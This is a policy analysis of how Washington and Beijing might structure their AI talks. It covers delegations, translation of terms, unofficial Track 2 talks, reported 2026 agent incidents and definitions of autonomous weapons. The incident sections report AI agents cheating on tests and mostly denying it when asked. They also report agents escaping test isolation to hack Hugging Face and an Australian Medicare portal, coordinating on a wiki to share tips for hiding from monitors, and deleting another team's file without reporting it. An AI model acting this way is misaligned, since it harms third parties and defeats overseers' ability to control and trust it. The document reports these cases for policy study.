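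The drawback is that trade comes first. When the two teams met in New York in September, the main item was a tariff truce due to expire on 10 November, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Washington was also pressing Beijing over rare-earth magnets. Xinhua covered the AI discussion in one sentence at the end of its report. The report was very short, so this is weak evidence of how the officials spent their time, but it suggests Beijing wanted to publicise trade more than AI.

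The alternatives also have drawbacks. Foreign ministries know how to run a dialogue, but they tend to bring other issues in the relationship into the talks, as Yang's did. Technology ministries understand the subject better but have less authority over the police, the armed forces or the banks.

It is also unclear whether the economic teams will keep responsibility for the AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry said follow-up would continue within the trade consultations, but the official Chinese list of September outcomes puts the dialogue under a separate heading from trade and doesn't name a lead ministry. Anyone preparing a session should settle this early, because if the dialogue belongs to the trade consultations, a breakdown over tariffs could also cancel the AI meeting.

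### Who else should be in the room

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend sending both senior officials, who can commit a government, and engineers, who can explain how to test a model, because probably neither group can do the other's job. They also recommend that the officials have as much political authority as the other side's.

They were responding to a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's small top leadership group. They feared Cai would make the first meeting political. The consultant Paul Triolo thought such authority would help only if both sides also brought "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise". In the end He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, which solved the problem of rank but not necessarily that of expertise. Neither government has said which specialists attended in New York.

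Senior involvement matters for another reason on the Chinese side. Kyle Chan of Brookings argued in October that officials there need a "green light from the top" before they can engage, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). In a practical format, the principals would open the session, approve a list of questions and leave the specialists to work through it. The two sides would have to exchange participant lists beforehand, with job descriptions as well as titles, so that people who test models meet their counterparts.

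Whether to include companies is a harder question. R. David Edelman of MIT, who takes part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, pointed out on the Brookings podcast that "intergovernmental" usually means companies and civil society are not invited. Edelman thought this awkward for AI, because private companies largely invented it and no state monopolises it. Singer wants Washington to work closely with the leading developers, partly because they can recognise when an innocent-looking answer would reveal a trade secret. Singer particularly wants officials to withhold specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger, and the methods testers use to make a model disclose sensitive data.

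The objection to involving companies is that they have their own interests. An American developer might use the meeting to argue against regulation or complain about a Chinese competitor. Singer accepts this risk but doesn't say whether company staff should take part in the meeting itself. Officials could get most of the benefit by consulting developers before and after the meeting, or inviting them to a separate Track 1.5 session.

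Barring companies from the talks would probably weaken the American delegation more than the Chinese one. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, has run its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled Anthropic's own. China could therefore send experienced testers who don't work for a company, while much of the comparable American expertise is in private companies.

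### How often to meet

The timing of the AI talks has so far followed the presidents' calendar. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) expected the May summit to be the first of four meetings between Trump and Xi that year. Hass argued that the two leaders had created a deadline by announcing the AI talks when they knew they would meet again in September. The deadline worked, but the New York session took place only days before Xi reached Washington.

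Summits are less useful for keeping specialists in touch. Ministers have many other things to settle in the days before a summit, and if the AI session is postponed, there is no obvious new date for it. The September texts set no schedule beyond the November exchange. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped that the November round would produce "a structured ongoing dialogue", but there is no public record that it did.

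MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists to meet frequently, with regular updates and perhaps a promise to make contact sooner if something urgent happens. Frequent meetings suit the subject better than an annual conference, because a description of the strongest models goes out of date within months. The two governments could keep ministerial sessions tied to summits and have the specialists meet on a fixed timetable, so that their work continues when the leaders have no plans to meet.

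But frequent meetings won't produce steady progress. Hass said seven years of unofficial talks had progressed in a "very jagged" way, with some rounds seeming to achieve nothing before sudden improvements. One unproductive session is therefore a poor reason to end a series of talks.

### Agreeing on translated terms

Interpreters can translate every word correctly and still leave the two sides with different ideas of what they discussed. The Chinese foreign ministry's readout of the Geneva talks, for example, said that the delegations had exchanged views on AI risks, global governance and 各自关切的其他问题, literally "other issues of concern to each side". The English version published by Geopolitechs has "other issues of mutual concern". The Chinese phrase allows each delegation to raise its own grievances, whereas the English suggests a shared list. Someone who read only the English could easily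 see the protest over chips as a departure from the agenda.

The 2026 talks have the same difficulty. In the November speech that previewed Shenzhen, Bessent spoke of exchanging "best practices" for testing advanced models. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report of the speech, uses 大模型测试规范, norms or standards for testing large models. A company may choose whether to adopt a best practice, but 规范 can also mean a standard that it has to follow. The report also changes Bessent's alerts about "serious incidents" into a channel for notifying "risks", and a government could know of many risks without having had an incident. Although this is a journalist's summary and not an official translation, it shows how an American offer of voluntary exchange can sound like rule-making in Chinese.

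Before the meeting, the two sides can reduce misunderstandings with little effort by exchanging short lists of key terms in both languages, with an example of something each term covers and something it doesn't. The examples matter most, because two officials may accept the same definition of "incident" and then disagree about whether the hacking of a particular hospital counts.

### Three views of what the talks are for

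The right delegation also depends on what the talks are meant to achieve, and analysts disagree about this.

MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists to compare how they test models and reduce risks. Each government would then take whatever steps it thought sensible. Sheehan calls these "parallel" actions, because neither side makes its steps conditional on the other's. The best argument for this approach is that it needs very little trust. If a government adopts a safety test for its own benefit, the other side doesn't have to verify it, and the government can keep using the test after a quarrel. MacCarthy and Schonander point to the 2024 presidential statement on nuclear weapons. They say the two governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each had its own reasons for following it.

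Such specialists could discuss loss-of-control risks and models that may behave differently when they recognise a test, both of which Sheehan suggested at the Brookings event in October. Sheehan also asked how to build "sandboxes", closed computing environments for testing, that would contain these models. But parallel measures are limited to what each country is willing to do alone. If both governments would prefer slower development but neither will slow down first, sharing information doesn't help.

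Triolo wants the dialogue to become a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments define red lines, acts that each side regards as unacceptable. The case for doing this early is that officials in a crisis have only hours to act, so they need to know already which acts the other side would treat as an attack and whom to call. A delegation for this purpose would need intelligence, cyber and military officials, including some who would answer that call. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines are too ambitious until the two sides have built some confidence.

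Chris McGuire goes furthest, and wants the talks to aim for safety agreements that would place "some constraints" on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The best reason for such agreements is that a country that holds back a dangerous model alone may lose ground to its rival, so it needs some assurance that the rival will hold back too. Neither technical exchange nor a crisis line provides that assurance. Such talks would need negotiators with legal authority and experts in verification, and the practical obstacles are large. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said at the October event that arms control was the wrong framework at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such a negotiation would require.

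The two governments' statements best fit technical exchange. They set up a dialogue "to exchange views", and Bessent's plan to share testing practices is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander proposed in July. The governments' agreement to create an incident channel partly supports Triolo's view, as does Bessent's later statement that no major military operation should start without human involvement, which resembles a red line. The governments have published nothing similar on cyber operations, biosecurity or model theft.

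McGuire's view has the least support, since both governments have rejected American companies' calls to slow down. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned against a drift towards global governance. His warning doesn't strictly exclude a deal between two countries. But a limit on the two countries that build most of the strongest models would affect everyone who uses those models, so Kratsios would probably object. The warning matters even for technical exchange, because MacCarthy and Schonander imagine the talks growing into a wider network of specialised officials from many countries. They insist that this network should make no rules, which might keep it within Kratsios's limits.

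Officials don't have to choose one view permanently. They could begin with technical exchange, add agreed procedures for emergencies, and leave constraints until both governments want them. The risk is that the two sides choose different views without noticing, as they did in Geneva. They would discover this before anyone travels if they first had to agree, in both languages, on one sentence stating the meeting's purpose.

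### What unofficial talks contribute

Participants in Track 2 talks can find such misunderstandings earlier and with less harm. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a series of these talks on AI and national security since 2019, and continued it through the freeze in official contact. In the summer of 2026, Edelman and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua jointly presented the series' work at a United Nations conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva.

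Edelman argues that the experts in these talks can explore where two policies might overlap, while governments keep "total deniability" if an idea fails. The experts also have more time than officials. Edelman, who has worked in government, said that people there cannot spend a hundred hours on a dialogue or write a fifty-page study of every question.

The series' effect on policy is harder to show. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that it helped lay the groundwork for the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. They also credit it with a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors, one of the topics officials were considering that May. Even if the series helped bring about the Geneva meeting, it evidently didn't prepare the agenda. Experts can make a subject respectable, but the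 two governments still have to agree on whether to discuss it at their own meeting.

A different Track 2 series is documented in more detail. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, two American participants describe several years of meetings with Chinese experts on military AI. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other was a former senior official who remained anonymous.

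Around 2020 the group was trying to write shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan said the two sides were "talking past each other" because the Chinese defined these weapons differently. They understood the difference only when both wrote down their definitions. Where the Americans said "system", the Chinese term was translated as "platform". In military English, a platform usually means the vehicle that carries a weapon, such as a ship or an aircraft, so the two words could lead to quite different rules.

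The group also used role-play to get past general principles. In one exercise, a weapon from "Green-Land" or "Blue-Land" killed the other country's pilot because of a faulty algorithm. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country that owned the weapon had already done a lot of work on safety and transparency. According to the anonymous official, the exercise persuaded the Chinese participants that they had to discuss details. The group went on to draft standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents.

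These ideas did reach officials, at least on the American side. The team met Pentagon staff before the session in Thailand in May 2024 and planned to brief them afterwards. The anonymous official also said that AI would probably not have been among the results of the 2023 presidential summit without Track 2 work. That may be right, but people who give their time to such talks have a reason to think they matter. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who also took part in Track 2 talks, told Magnier in *Nuclear weapons and poison pills* that both sides wanted to define "autonomous weapon" and "human involvement". Her account suggests only that the unofficial talks were working on the right questions.

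Track 2 has limits that better organisation won't remove. The Chinese experts may have little freedom to depart from official positions. The anonymous former official assumed that every meeting included somebody collecting intelligence on the Americans, and didn't mind, because an intelligence report would reach Beijing faster. On that assumption, participants should say nothing they would not want a government to read.

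### Signs that a format is failing

Outsiders rarely see these meetings, but they can watch for several warning signs, the most obvious being a drift to trade. Some complaint about export controls is normal, and both governments may feel obliged to include one in their readouts. It becomes a problem when a session on AI produces news about tariffs and chips but no technical question for the next meeting. This is the most likely failure in the present format because the same ministers are responsible for both subjects.

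Unequal ranks are another warning sign. A vice premier who faces a deputy assistant secretary will probably read out a prepared position, and the junior official will have no authority to answer it. Talks are just as unproductive when the two sides' ranks are reversed. If one side's ministers keep attending while the other side sends substitutes, the second government has probably lost interest, whatever it writes in its readouts.

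A lack of technical staff is harder to see from outside. Curi and Caputo's sources expected that working-level meetings might follow the New York session on the Monday, but neither government has described any. Officials inside the process can check whether the specialists have spoken since the last session. If the specialists meet only when their ministers do, they have little chance to work through a technical problem.

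The last warning is that a government may suspend talks over an unrelated dispute. RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, wrote a week after the Geneva meeting that nobody could fully separate talks on AI from the wider US-China relationship. Two months later, the Chinese foreign ministry suspended talks with Washington on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi warned Trump about Taiwan again in May 2026, though CSIS saw little change from earlier Chinese statements.

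The AI dialogue has not yet faced a test of that kind. New American chip restrictions in November did not stop the presidents from meeting three days later. Still, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal could strain the relationship, and AsiaOne reports that the tariff questions will probably be left to the presidents' meeting in Miami. A dispute over Taiwan would be more dangerous for the talks, because Beijing has already suspended a weapons dialogue in protest over the island.

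## Preparing the talks on unexpected model behaviour

Of the three May topics, unexpected model behaviour now has the most public evidence. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Before the first meeting, officials need to divide the topic into kinds of problem, because a badly configured test needs a different remedy from an agent that hides its work.

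### Four kinds of unexpected behaviour

The simplest kind is a malfunction, a fault in the model or in the equipment around it. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company configured the test wrongly, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI reported that a similar mistake in tests run by outside laboratories gave its models access to the public internet. According to the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, Anthropic's three incidents also began in a partner's test environment. A configuration error explains how Meta's model reached the internet, but not why it then attacked another organisation.

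That second step belongs to another kind, an agent acting beyond its permissions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for this in July, using cybersecurity tasks with fixed rules. It counted a run as cheating if the model broke those rules, for example by looking up the answer online or attacking systems outside the task. *最新安全评估报告*, by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026), gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit it when asked. The institute cautioned that this doesn't prove a human-like intention to deceive.

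A model's behaviour can also differ between testing and use, which matters because governments and companies rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. During limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not captured. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. OpenAI's explanation is that tests for shorter tasks may miss what a model does over a long one. The case isn't evidence that the model recognised its tests and behaved better in them, which is the possibility Sheehan wanted specialists to discuss.

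Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct or stop a system, has no complete public example. The nearest may be DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers found OpenAI's agents had used it as a private message board for about two months. AI agents made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips for cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. OpenAI could presumably have switched the agents off if it had known. Whether this counts as loss of control therefore depends on whether the term requires that nobody could have stopped the agents or only that nobody did. The two governments should agree on this before they use the term.

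### The Australian health portal

The best record of a company warning a foreign government about its own agent comes from Australia, where the government tabled almost a hundred pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them.

An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the public models' usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. 卢's report for Chinese state television said the agent entered the institute's own portal, so an official who relies on that account would name the wrong portal. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services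 Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June. It was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened.

OpenAI discovered the break-in by searching back through billions of agent runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days after the internal record and 83 days after the break-in. It sent the warning to an email address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email in a daily check the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

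OpenAI wrote in that email that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or passwords. Albanese made the case public about two weeks later and said nobody's personal information was believed to have been accessed, as SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

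OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government added nine days because a message of national importance went to an ordinary inbox. Australia is an American ally, and nothing suggests that a Chinese agency would have heard sooner.

### The Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, was more serious. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "still the most severe event we've seen", according to MPR News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026).

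The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. An unreleased research model caused most of the damage. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but from May they found ways to exchange messages and get online.

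An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the system without knowing how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were online again, and on 11 July they were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

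Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to separate real threats from routine noise, flagged the break-in. The company reported it to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose agents were responsible, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and it connected them to Hugging Face the next day. It notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after the agents had got in. People familiar with the investigation gave a similar order of events in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, saying that OpenAI noticed well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

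Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the attack. The agency didn't yet know that another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal five weeks earlier.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents kept going for days after they found the answer because they misunderstood how OpenAI would mark it, and the extra effort gained them nothing. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI was not running its usual monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

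This is mostly OpenAI's account of its own failure, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped the company, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour. The account is unflattering enough to be credible. OpenAI had signs of trouble about seven weeks before it understood them, and the people who saw the first signs did not handle the July outage. A government that wants to learn from the case should ask about OpenAI's procedures for handling such signs as well as about the model.

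### The Chinese model's part

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who has argued for narrow talks, uses the case to argue for cooperation. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the agent.

Hugging Face describes a narrower role for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to help reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face contained the attack by closing the flaws, rebuilding machines and replacing passwords, and doesn't credit GLM-5.2 with any of that.

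So a Chinese model helped an American company understand an attack by American agents, but there is no evidence that it stopped them. This is still a good example for Chinese officials to use. They should not claim that the model stopped the attack, because an American delegate who has read Hugging Face's page could easily dispute that.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its own work twice after the attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it ran smaller experiments.

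The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access.

The second pause began on the last day of the New York talks. Neither government has said whether the American delegation knew about the incident or mentioned it. With a working incident channel, Chinese officials would at least know whether to expect a call about an incident like this.

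Both pauses resemble the parallel measures that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, since OpenAI acted for its own reasons and didn't wait for a Chinese company to do the same. OpenAI says the delay to its largest run was costly. But the full pauses lasted two weeks or less, so we can't tell from them whether a company would stop if a competitor were about to overtake it.

### How often agents cheat

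Officials can't judge from incidents alone how common the behaviour is. In December 2026 the American company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), it covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and the testers repeat each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent told to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

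OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Gray Swan also tested Chinese models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst, along with one from the American chipmaker Nvidia. It gives no figures for them but ranks them better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so their rates were no higher than about 51%. The gap between Google's two models is therefore wider than the gap between Astra and either Chinese model. How a company trains a particular model seems to matter more than the country it is based in.

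These figures are not comparable with the British ones, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks is also only limited evidence of a low rate on nearly impossible ones, and the Hugging Face attack began on tasks of that kind. Cheating is still worth measuring. InternetUA cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. OpenAI suspects something similar happened with its research model, whose complex cheating became more frequent and earned rewards during one training run.

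### What each country can bring

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main American testing body, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor tested an OpenAI model jointly with the British institute in 2024. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, which Xiao says emphasise frontier model evaluations and close cooperation with companies. The order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, according to an October article in the legal publication Lawfare. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. This refusal may make it hard for American delegates to explain the framework to Chinese officials.

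China's main rules are compulsory. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to assess the service's security and file with the cyberspace regulator. A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out what to test. Most of its categories concern what a model produces, such as forbidden political content or discrimination, rather than what an agent does.

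Voluntary Chinese documents are more closely related to unexpected model behaviour. Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025, with warning thresholds for dangers including loss of control. In 2024 a think tank under the industry ministry released safety commitments that 17 companies signed. Chinese delegates could therefore explain a detailed public filing system and a serious voluntary framework, while the Americans have more experience of testing frontier models with the companies that make them.

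Both countries' official arrangements leave a gap for models that companies use only internally. The American framework applies shortly before a model's release, and the Chinese filing rules apply to services for the public. The agent in the Australian portal and the main model in the Hugging Face attack were for internal use only, so neither arrangement would necessarily have covered them. What each government knows about its companies' internal models would be a good agenda item, but a sensitive one, because the governments might know very little.

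### What rivals can share

The most systematic guide to safe exchange comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They ask four questions about any proposed cooperation:

- Would it advance the most dangerous AI capabilities worldwide?
- Would it help the rival catch up or pull ahead?
- Would it expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's infrastructure?
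- Would it give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software?

The researchers apply these questions to four areas of work. Verification and protocols seem easier to share. Verification means methods for checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into its training. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. The researchers consider shared infrastructure and evaluations harder, but they don't advise governments to avoid them.

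Protocols are relatively safe to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. For example, OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A Chinese laboratory could adopt that rule without learning anything about OpenAI's models. Evaluations are riskier to share because testers often use special techniques to draw out the most a model can do, and developers can adopt some of these techniques. Asking a model to "think step by step", for instance, began as a simple way to get better answers and is now part of how some developers run their models.

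Verification also carries risks, because an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also learn about its security systems. Bucknall and colleagues think a narrow design can reduce this problem. They compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries photograph each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

Their conclusions are careful judgements, not measurements. The researchers didn't compare the benefits of each area, so an easy topic could still be useless. They wrote in April 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026 gave both governments a stronger reason to accept some risk. Their historical example is encouraging, though. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important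 about the weapons.

Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing could mean sharing protocols, which is easy, or sharing evaluations, which is hard. A protocol describes when a company should test a model and who may stop its release, while an evaluation is the test itself. Officials should decide which they mean before they promise either.

### From shared words to joint exercises

**Vocabulary** is the safest thing to exchange, because a definition reveals almost nothing about what a model can do. The Brookings and Tsinghua series has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks and produced three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Officials could start from those reports and would mainly need to decide how the terms apply to real cases, such as the agents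 on the German wiki.

**Incident categories** are slightly more sensitive. MPR News describes several cases that could test them. OpenAI's agents used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, in unexpected ways but reached only public information. Transluce, an independent research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on an Education Department website and failed. The Australian agent succeeded. Officials could agree on which of these cases count as incidents, and how serious they are, without disclosing any of their own. Bucknall and colleagues add that officials would have to specify what information goes to whom.

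Unlike a blank form, a completed one can reveal a great deal. In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI told every reader that an unreleased model could find and combine unknown software flaws. A government might leave such details out of a notification and describe only the harm, the systems affected and whether the agent was still active.

**Test methods** vary more in how much they reveal. A method for detecting cheating on office tasks reveals what the tester worries about, but little about how strong any model is. A test of whether an agent could disable a power grid might reveal how the grid works. Even for harmless subjects, the two sides should share a test's design but not its questions. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

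Specialists would also need to compare their test conditions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. An American and a Chinese laboratory could therefore test the same model honestly and reach opposite conclusions because only one had left the safeguards on. Xiao wants a joint technical working group on malfunctions to meet regularly and compare evaluation methods, expectations for pre-release testing, and ways of classifying risk. Test conditions would be a practical first subject for the group.

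**Test results** directly show what a model can do and where it fails. For an unreleased model, they could also reveal that it exists and how far ahead its developer is. Results for public models are much less sensitive, since companies like Gray Swan can test them without the developer's help.

Even those results could cause a quarrel, because both countries have used technical findings against each other's products. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that agents built on one of the models were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database later reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.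 A delegation that brings test results should begin with the failures of its own country's models.

**Joint exercises** can reveal the most, but the risks and what each side learns depend on the type of exercise. In a joint technical test, each side may need access to the other's models and testing systems, and a hostile partner could use that access to steal from them or tamper with them. The American and British institutes accepted that risk as allies. In a tabletop exercise, which needs no model, officials could work through an invented version of the Hugging Face attack, with each delegation receiving only part of the evidence, and decide when they would contact the other side. They would learn little about the other government's AI but would see how it makes decisions, which is also sensitive.

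The two countries could also run a joint test without giving each other access to their systems. They would agree on a test, each run it in its own laboratory on the same older open-weight model, and compare the results. Any difference would give the specialists a concrete technical question for their next meeting.

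## Preparing the talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

Washington and Beijing can agree to discuss autonomous weapons and still have different weapons in mind, because they define the term differently.

The American definition is in Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and could stop it. The directive doesn't ban any weapon, but it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that protect crewed ships from incoming missiles.

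China gave its position in a working paper for United Nations talks in July 2022. The paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and proposes to prohibit only the unacceptable ones. It lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, and analysts generally understand that a weapon must have all five at once to count as unacceptable.

The American definition covers weapons that may need extra scrutiny, while the Chinese one covers weapons that nobody should have. An American delegate who calls the Chinese list too narrow is therefore partly comparing a review procedure with a proposed ban.

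### One weapon under both definitions

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, shows how much the American and Chinese definitions of an autonomous weapon differ. A crew launches the drone towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles until it detects a radar signal that matches one in its memory, then dives into the source and detonates its warhead. Nobody approves the particular target. Under the American directive, the Harpy is clearly an autonomous weapon. The table compares it with the Chinese criteria.

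| Chinese criterion | Does the original Harpy meet it? |
|---|---|
| Lethal: it carries enough explosive or other means to kill | Yes |
| Autonomous: no human intervenes during the whole task | Mostly, since the crew chooses the area but not the target |
| Impossible to stop once started | Probably, since it works without an operator after launch |
| Indiscriminate: it kills regardless of conditions and targets | No, it attacks only certain radar signals |
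| Evolving: it learns and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect | No |

The Harpy fails two of the five tests for an unacceptable weapon, so it does not count as one. It may not be acceptable either, because the Chinese paper says that humans must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Many real weapons could fall into neither of the paper's two categories.

Few armed forces would want a weapon that meets all five criteria, because it would attack anyone, including its owner's troops, and using it would already violate the laws of war. China would therefore give up almost nothing by agreeing to ban such weapons. American delegates could still accept the ban as a starting point and then ask about the weapons it leaves out. Before the meeting, each side could sort the same ten real or invented weapons into its own categories. Delegates would learn more from comparing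 the results than from exchanging definitions again.

According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the American and Chinese experts in the Brookings and Tsinghua group wrote separate glossaries so that each side could see precisely what the other meant.

Neither government's definition requires AI. The Harpy predates modern machine learning and follows fixed rules. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that existing approaches to autonomous weapons suit such systems but overlook the problems of newer ones. A newer system's reasoning may be hard to interpret, its behaviour can shift with new inputs, and its performance can decline after deployment. A delegation could therefore discuss autonomous weapons at length without raising any of these problems.

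The more important omission is the large share of military AI that is not a weapon. During the war with Iran, AI tools including Anthropic's Claude sorted satellite and signals intelligence and flagged possible targets for commanders, according to Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Humans then decided what to strike. Such a tool falls outside both governments' definitions, even if its mistake leads to an attack.

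### From Lima to Shenzhen

The presidents of the two countries have reportedly reached two understandings on military AI. The evidence for the first is much better.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the nuclear commitment in their accounts of the meeting, and experts on both sides still cite it. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua both mention it in their replies to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a study from the Brookings and Tsinghua series.

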